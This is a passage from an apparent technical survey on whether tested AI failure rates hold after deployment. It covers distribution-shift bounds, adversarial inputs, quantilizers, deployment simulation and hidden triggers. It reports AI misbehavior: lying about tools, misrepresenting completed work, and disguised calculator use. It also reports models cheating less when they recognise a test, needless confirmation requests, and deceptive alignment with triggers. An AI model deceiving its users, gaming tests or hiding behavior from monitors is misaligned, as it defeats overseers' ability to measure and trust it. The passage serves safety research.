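| Largest density ratio | K·P(B) | K = 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | √((1 + χ²)·P(B)) | χ² = 99 | 10⁻² | 1.0% (χ² = 99.8) |
| KL divergence | (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/P(B)) | 1 nat | 0.12 | 9.3% (0.60 nats) |
| Total variation | P(B) + TV | TV = 0.01 | about 10⁻² | 10% (TV = 0.10) |

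All four bounds are correct for the hospital, but the last two are about 100 times the true rate. They are that high because they must also hold if the extra probability falls mostly on prompts that always fail.

A lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a paper on communication theory, includes the first two bounds as special cases. It uses the Rényi divergence D_α, which gives more weight to very large density ratios as α increases. Rearranged, the lemma is

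Q(B) ≤ [exp(D_α)·P(B)]^((α − 1)/α).

This is the chi-squared bound when α = 2, and it approaches the density-ratio bound as α grows without limit. The exponent determines how much of the original guarantee remains. Before multiplying by the factor for the size of the shift, a P(B) of 10⁻⁶ contributes 10⁻³ for α = 2, 10⁻⁴ for α = 3 and the full 10⁻⁶ in the limit. A developer who can rule out very large density ratios therefore benefits more from a low failure rate in testing.

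The KL bound depends on P(B) only through its logarithm, so making the system safer under P barely improves it. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) gives a more precise version that lowers the 12% in the table to 9.5%. Even with this version, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% after a shift of 1 nat would require a P(B) of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

They also prove a bound that suits shifts in which a few inputs change much more than the rest:

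Q(B) ≤ γ·P(B) + Σ max(Q(x) − γP(x), 0).

The developer can choose any γ. The sum is the probability left over after allowing each input to become γ times likelier. Suppose 0.1% of deployment traffic consists of prompts that have become more common by an unknown factor, and no other prompt has become more than 100 times likelier. With γ = 100, the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³, or 0.11%.

K, χ² and the KL divergence are all infinite when Q includes inputs outside P's support. If 2% of deployment prompts are in a language that never occurs under P, the failure rate on those prompts could be anything from 0% to 100%, and no number of tests under P can narrow that range. The developer can only assume that all of those prompts fail and add 2 percentage points to the bound.

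### Ordinary changes in use

To allow for a shift, a developer can aim for a lower failure rate in testing. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ in deployment when K = 1,000 requires certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ under P, which takes 3 billion tests without a failure at 95% confidence. If the developer knows only that χ² is at most 99, the target falls to 10⁻¹⁴ and the number of tests rises to 300 trillion. Testing on inputs sampled directly from Q would take 3 million tests. A developer who knows the density ratio of each input can also reuse the tests from P and weight each failure by its ratio, as in importance sampling.

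Q is usually unknown before deployment, and even a small change in writing style can make K enormous, because the ratios for a prompt's tokens multiply, as they do for long replies in importance sampling. K is much smaller if only the mix of topics changes and prompts on each topic stay the same. Each prompt's ratio then equals its topic's ratio, which gives K = 1,000 in the hospital example. But nurses may phrase dose conversions differently from the people whose prompts the developer tested, and the chatbot may get more than 1% of theirs wrong. Failure rates can be very sensitive to such details, as RareTrap's estimates were to the choice of prompt distribution, and developers need production data to measure how far real prompts have moved.

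### An attacker who chooses the input

Under greedy decoding, any prompt that causes a failure has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ under P. An attacker who sends that prompt every time makes it at least a million times more likely, so K·P(B) is at least 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Reducing ε doesn't help, because K rises by at least the factor by which ε falls. If 1% of users are attackers who know such a prompt, the overall failure rate is about 1%, or 10,000 times the tested rate.

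A small ε protects against an attacker who can only choose from random prompts. Suppose the attacker draws k prompts from P and sends the most dangerous one. The probability of sending any particular prompt is at most k times its probability under P, so the failure rate is at most kε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 prompts, that is 0.1%. Real attackers do better by using the model's answers or its gradients to decide what to try next.

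An image classifier's accuracy can fall much further when inputs are chosen to fool it than when they vary at random. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. Random rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by up to 30%. The researchers then tried 775 combinations of angle and position for each image, which requires only the classifier's answers, and counted the image as misclassified if any combination fooled the classifier. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

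Following gradients works well for finding harmful changes to individual pixels, but for rotations and shifts it was far less effective than trying every combination. A tester who relied on gradients would have thought the classifiers much safer than they were. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image, and classifying by majority vote over several changed copies, raised ImageNet accuracy to 56% when every combination was tried, compared with 34% for training on random changes alone.

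The mixed claim does hold against an attacker, because it limits f(x) for every prompt.

### An agent whose actions change its inputs

A system's own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar inputs, even without an attacker. Researchers have studied this in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Suppose the agent's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. One mistake can take a car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, and ε does not describe the agent's behavior there.

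Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, then

expected cost of the agent ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 1. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would be at most Tε, or 0.01.

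*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains the T² factor. Suppose the agent never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost at that step and every later one. The first mistake happens at any given step with probability of about ε, and a mistake at step t adds T − t + 1 to the total cost. The sum over all steps is about εT²/2, which is 0.5 in the example. Ross and colleagues describe a similar case in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. The program errs once in 10,000 predictions when it receives the correct previous item, but makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in 100 steps when it receives its own previous output.

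The quadratic growth is in the number of bad steps. The chance that the agent makes any mistake in 100 steps is still at most Tε, or 1%, because until its first mistake it is in the same situations as the expert (assuming the expert always acts the same way in the same situation). The average of 0.5 bad steps per run comes from the 1% of runs that go wrong, each with about 50 bad steps. A developer who counts a whole run as one failure therefore needs to allow only for linear growth, but each failure may be far more harmful than a single wrong action.

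Errors compound less if the expert could recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake would add to the cost if the expert took over afterwards. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.05. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to lower this rate by running the agent, asking the expert what to do in the situations that come up, and retraining on all the data collected so far. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* shows that asking the expert in this way doesn't help in the worst case.

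Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of demonstrations needed for simple copying can grow linearly with T, instead of quadratically, if the expert is deterministic, the agent uses the same parameters at every step, and training minimizes −log p for the expert's actions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between agent and expert didn't widen on longer tasks, once they adjusted the reward for task length.

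This result is consistent with the T²ε bound, which is still the best possible if the developer knows only the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues get a better bound by analyzing errors over whole runs. Quadratic growth remains in the worst case for experts who act randomly and for agents with separate parameters for each step.

A tester can also count a whole run as one safety test, drawing a starting situation and letting the agent act until the end. The agent's later inputs already reflect its earlier mistakes, so the tester doesn't need to correct for compounding errors. This takes longer, and the resulting guarantee covers only runs of the tested length that start in the tested situations.

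### When the assumptions of a worst-case claim fail

A worst-case claim holds for any mix of inputs from X but does not cover inputs outside X. If 1% of deployment inputs are outside X, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is at most 1%.

A proof might show that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8/255 of the full range. If the camera is then tilted slightly, some pixels at the edge between a black area and a white one change from black to white, which is about 32 times the permitted change. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but it is far outside the set of images the proof covers.

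*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared the CIFAR-10 test images with rotated, scaled and shifted copies, and found that none of the copies fell within the usual limits on pixel changes. A classifier certified only within those limits can therefore misclassify every rotated image without violating its guarantee. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes doesn't make it withstand rotations.

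One remedy is to extend X to include the changed inputs. Three numbers describe a rotation and a shift, so a program can check ranges of these numbers instead of ranges of pixel values. But fog, glare and dirt on the lens each need their own description, and protecting against one kind of change can reduce protection against another.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple classification task with one informative feature and many weak ones, a classifier can hardly withstand both small changes to every feature and small shifts of the image. To withstand the changes to features, it should rely on the informative one. But shifting the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move that feature to any of 49 positions, so to withstand shifts, the classifier should ignore those positions and use the weak features elsewhere.

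Even when every input is inside X, a worst-case claim can also hold formally but fail to ensure safety because the developer described the bad event wrongly. For example, if an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid robustness proof may guarantee the same mistake for every nearby image.

The description of the environment that a proof assumes can also be wrong. The ACAS Xu networks consider only two aircraft. If a third is nearby, their advice still has every property that the verifiers proved, but following it could cause a collision with the third aircraft. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop recommended stating such assumptions explicitly.

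A guarantee can also depend on the computer that runs the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images that exploit verifiers that ignore the rounding errors mentioned earlier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of a computer's arithmetic operations and misbehave only on certain machines. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

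### Claims that hold for every distribution near P

A distributionally robust claim falls between the distributional and worst-case claims. It states that Q(B) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in a chosen set. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) express a wide range of safety properties in this form in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. If the set contains only P, the claim is an ordinary distributional claim. If the set contains, for each x in X, the distribution that always produces x, the claim is the mixed claim, or the worst-case claim when ε = 0. Most distributionally robust claims use the set of distributions within a stated distance of P.

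Proving such claims from a network's layers is hard. Berrada and colleagues studied how far networks can be guaranteed to be less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, under any noise distribution from a given class. They raised the guaranteed AUROC from 5% to 23%, which is still below the 50% that random guessing would achieve. The networks may do much better than this guarantee.

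Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid analyzing the network. They need only its results on a sample from P, so their method works for large classifiers of ImageNet photographs. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common:

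H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

For a yes-or-no event such as B, their bound for all distributions within a distance ρ of P simplifies to

Q(B) ≤ sin²(arcsin √P(B) + arccos(1 − ρ²)),

as long as ρ isn't too close to 1. With P(B) = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.023% for ρ = 0.01 and 2.0% for ρ = 0.1. If the developer knows P(B) only from a sample, the bound holds with a stated confidence.

Critics can object that the developer has to choose ρ before knowing Q, and that a set large enough to include realistic shifts also includes very unlikely ones that affect only the failing inputs. For the hospital, at a distance of 0.22 from P, the bound is 9.5%, while the true failure rate is 0.1%. Weber and colleagues respond by considering particular kinds of shift, such as a change in how common each class is. The developer can then use the expected proportions to calculate the distance. In the hospital example, this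 requires only the share of dose conversions before and after the shift. This makes ρ easier to justify, although the bound remains pessimistic.

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) also object that total variation distance and KL divergence can be large even when the inputs barely change. If every photo in deployment is slightly darker than any photo in testing, P and Q have no inputs in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the inputs that turns P into Q, which is small for slightly darker photos.

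A small change to an image can still flip a classifier's answer, so a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit the failure rate. Kumar and colleagues add a random change to each input before classifying it. If the change is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a shift with a Wasserstein distance of d raises the failure rate by at most erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. For d = 0.1σ, that is 4 percentage points. The guarantee also covers attackers who choose how much to change each image, provided that the average change is at most d. As with randomized smoothing, it applies only to the system with the added noise.

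This bound adds to the failure rate instead of multiplying it, so it can't guarantee that a very low rate stays very low. Keeping the increase below 10⁻⁶ would require an average change of less than 2.5 millionths of σ. An attacker limited to a small average change can leave most images alone and make larger changes to a few.

### Limiting the density ratio by design

For a system that chooses actions, a designer can set the density ratio instead of estimating it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution. An ordinary optimizer always picks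 the highest-scoring action.

Each action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and all other actions get a probability of zero. The density-ratio bound therefore applies with K = 1/q. As long as costs can't be negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer would cause one with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ if q = 0.1, and at most 10⁻³ if q = 0.001.

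The limit holds even if the designer chose a bad score. MIRI's example is a system that trades stocks for profit and ignores whether it causes a crash. An optimizer would cause a crash every time if that were the most profitable action, but a quantilizer can multiply the probability of a crash by at most 1/q. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

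A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. If 1% of base actions are catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause a catastrophe every time. Using human actions as the base partly addresses this, since people can judge how often such actions cause disasters. But a developer would probably have to train a model to imitate people, and the model's errors would weaken the guarantee. If the model is 50 times as likely as people to take a catastrophic action, the limit on the probability of catastrophe rises from 1/q to 50/q times the human rate. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

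Taylor also showed that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes six decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, and a catastrophe requires a particular combination of all six. The quantilizer can make each of these actions ten times more likely, and so the combination a million times more likely. A catastrophe with a base probability of 10⁻⁶ could then become certain.

The designer can avoid this by ranking complete plans and choosing one at random from the top 10%, which limits the ratio to 10 for the whole sequence but makes the system less capable. If the six decisions are independent, only one base plan in a million is in the top 10% at every step, so most of the plans this quantilizer chooses will be much less impressive than that one.

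## Predicted and observed failure rates in deployed language models

To use the bounds in the previous section, a developer needs to know how far the deployment distribution Q is from the tested distribution P, which is rarely possible before release. A more direct check is to forecast a failure rate, release the model and then measure the rate in real use. OpenAI has done this for ChatGPT with a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes and evaluates the method.

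### Replaying conversations with the new model

Deployment simulation uses conversations with the current model to forecast how its successor will behave. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic, delete everything that follows each message in its conversation, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge, here GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehavior, assesses only that reply, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same judge assesses a random sample of the new model's real replies.

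Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions, which reason in text before replying. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so the rates may not apply to them.

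The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty or shortcuts, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They had also registered three hypotheses:

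1. The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was for GPT-5.2.
2. They are more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
3. No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

### How close the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

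| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
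| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across all 20 categories and three releases, two of which were analyzed in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehavior are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

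The formal test of the first hypothesis agrees. If the judge flags K of N replies, a forecast p has a loss of

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the observed count. The simulation had a lower loss than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The experiment therefore gives no support to the claim that simulating a deployment beats assuming that nothing changes. A few categories decided the result. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools roughly offset its large loss on untrue facts, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have been almost tied.

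Deployment simulation did better in categories whose rates changed. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, its prediction was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, selecting the categories that changed puts a forecast of "no change" at a disadvantage, and a developer can't know before release which categories will change.

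The evidence for the second hypothesis is suggestive. The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected a programming error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size for a safety claim. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

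The third hypothesis held. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. A behavior at the threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit noticing any behavior that appears ten times. The only evidence that it would is one case, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behavior was fairly common.

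All these comparisons use the same judge before and after release, so a consistent mistake by the judge doesn't show up as a forecasting error. If the judge missed half of all lies in both samples, a forecast could match the observed rate while both were half the true rate. The judge also reads the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and this method may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

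### The largest error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, which is about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits each error into two factors:

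observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast).

The first factor holds the model and the conversations fixed, so any difference comes from the test environment. The second compares two replays in the same environment to measure the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The factors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate despite containing two errors.

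The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shift from P to Q therefore caused less error than the slight mismatch between the system tested and the system in use, which the bounds in the previous section assume doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the production software. They say they have since fixed this.

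The small effect of the changed conversations is encouraging, but the shift was mild, since both models served the same product a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and for the typical category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the drift. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

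A simulated conversation also ends after one reply, so the new model never continues from its own earlier replies. In imitation learning, errors compound when a model has to continue from its own earlier outputs. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments with chat.

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first. This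 rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehavior rates close to the real ones. Because the model was the same, this is evidence that the simulated environment is faithful, but not that it can accurately forecast a new model's behavior.

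### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers don't have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

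In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the misalignment rates forecast from WildChat and the rates observed in production. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. The WildChat simulation also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations were years older than GPT-5.1.

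The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehavior related to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. The errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories when measured by the raw ratio of forecast to observed rates. A few very rare failures can dominate such ratios, but the errors were also significantly larger by a measure that allows for small counts. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

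Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding it matters more for some behaviors, such as concealed uncertainty, for which the error roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison.

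Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and they ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. Both methods may mostly measure common flaws such as made-up facts, so this agreement doesn't show that either predicts failure rates in use. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favor models from OpenAI, its developer. They could check forecasts against production traffic only for their own company's models, and Williams and colleagues urge other developers to do the same for theirs.

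### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. Unlike most causes of distribution shift, it depends on the model, which can detect the shift and change its behavior in response. A failure rate measured in tests the model can recognize may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in use.

Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of conversations from simulated deployments. The giveaways in the traditional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

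These percentages put a lower limit on the total variation distance introduced in the previous section. If one yes-or-no question separates two distributions this well, the distance between them is at least 93.5 percentage points, and the corresponding bound allows almost any failure rate in deployment.

Suppose a model lies in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it guessed which were which as accurately as GPT-5.2, it would lie in 0.95% of production conversations, but traditional tests would find lies in at most 0.011% of conversations. A deployment simulation would find about the same rate as in production.

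Because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 1.2–26.8% of traditional alignment tests but only 0.018% of production conversations. Reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model appeared in 62–76% of those tests and 0.12% of production conversations. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

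A model's written reasoning can understate its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has since looked for awareness in its models' internal activations. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

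It isn't obvious whether safety tests will overstate or understate a model's failure rate in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests overstated the failure rate. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap between test and production results was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

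A small experiment with a newer model found the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a test that Fable 5.2 recognized would have understated its cheating rate on this task by a factor of about five. Because awareness of being tested can raise or lower the measured rate, no fixed correction can turn a result from a recognizable test into a forecast for deployment.

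### Failures too rare to simulate

Random sampling can miss rare failures even when the sampled conversations are realistic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. If no failure appeared, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce this failure about ten times a day.

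OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its experiments can practically measure is one in 200,000 messages. Forecasts become imprecise at rates well above that. GPT-5.2's observed rate for extremism, 0.9 per 100,000, is only about two replies in a sample of 200,000.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rates of rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. This can't reveal failures that depend on something new, such as a tool the previous model lacked, because the old conversations don't show how people will use it.

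## Hidden triggers and irreversible harm

Failures that depend on something new are one reason why some researchers argue that good average behavior is not enough for the most serious harms. Their argument has three premises:

1. Testers can run a model only on inputs they can produce.
2. A model could behave well on all of those inputs and badly on a trigger, a rare feature of the input that appears only in deployment.
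3. The first failure could cause harm that nobody can reverse, so the developer could not learn from it.

If all three hold, a clean test record is weak evidence of safety, however many tests it contains.

### When average performance is enough

The third premise separates two kinds of setting. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until 2024, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but the developer can retrain it on the new inputs before the losses become large.

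The formal version has three quantities. A single decision can cost at most ρ, the system makes k decisions before retraining takes a mistake into account, and it makes T decisions in all. The goal is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of at most about

ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and k is 10. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit on total losses is about $1,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is about $100,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking, so average performance is the right thing to measure. Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for simple (convex) learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof. The argument also requires an accurate measure of how good each decision is.

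In a high-stakes setting, one decision could destroy most of what is valuable. The harm ρ from that decision is then about as large as the total value, so a limit of ρk√T doesn't rule out any outcome. Retraining afterward doesn't help because the harm has already happened.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano points out that a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. But its members would have time to notice and respond.

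When the stakes are high, Christiano wants a guarantee that a system never fails too badly, even on new kinds of input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts his approach of requiring a model to always behave acceptably and to perform well on average. Only the first requirement needs a worst-case claim, which can be much less detailed than a full description of good behavior.

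Searching for failures and training them away is unlikely to establish a worst-case safety claim. In Christiano's hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th takes over a year and the 35th over a thousand years. The outside world can also produce far more varied situations than any search can. Proof avoids the search but requires a precise specification of unacceptable behavior, which Christiano considers the harder problem.

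### A model that behaves well only in tests

The second premise is most worrying if the model can recognize a test. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and plans to act differently later. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), by Mark Xu of ARC, treats this as a problem of rare failures.

Xu's example is an AI engineering assistant that should never propose anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as a doomsday device. A deceptive assistant would avoid such proposals in tests. However good it is at recognizing tests, it probably fails to recognize one occasionally, so its failure probability in tests is small but higher than a harmless assistant's.

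Suppose the judge flags a proposal only if it has 20 particular features at once. If each feature occurs in one proposal in 100 and they are independent, a harmless assistant's proposal has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of being flagged. A deceptive assistant produces all 20 together whenever it mistakes a test for real use, say once in 10¹² tests. A million random tests would almost certainly produce no flags for either assistant. An estimate from the models' internals could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still distinguish the two.

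A deceptive model that can't distinguish tests from real use could still misbehave without a trigger. It could do so at random, rarely enough that tests would probably miss it but often enough that it would eventually happen in deployment.

### Testing on a distribution that includes everything

Wu and Hilton suggest a test for deceptive alignment that builds on Xu's work. The tester chooses a distribution P that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimates the probability of a catastrophe under P. If the estimate is reliably zero, no input can cause a catastrophe, so the distributional claim is also a worst-case claim.

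In the earlier example, the model failed on one of 2⁸⁰ possible strings. If the strings were 128 bits long, the failure probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and ruling out a failure this rare by random sampling would take about 10³⁹ tests without a failure.

An estimator must therefore distinguish a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, from zero. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments were about 30 orders of magnitude more likely. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, their method for combining parts of recorded activations, can't produce a positive estimate below 2⁻³² from 65,536 prompts. It would need 2⁶⁴ prompts, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, to produce an estimate as low as 2⁻¹²⁸.

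Even a perfectly calibrated estimate may not help distinguish a safe model from one with a hidden trigger. Xu describes a collection of functions in which half never output 1 and the other half do so on exactly one of N inputs, and no efficient method can tell them apart. The reasonable estimate of the probability that a function outputs 1 is therefore 1/(2N) for every function. As with the SHA-256 example, this is correct on average but wrong for each individual function. With N = 2¹²⁸, a tester would assign a safe model and a model with a trigger the same failure probability, 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹.

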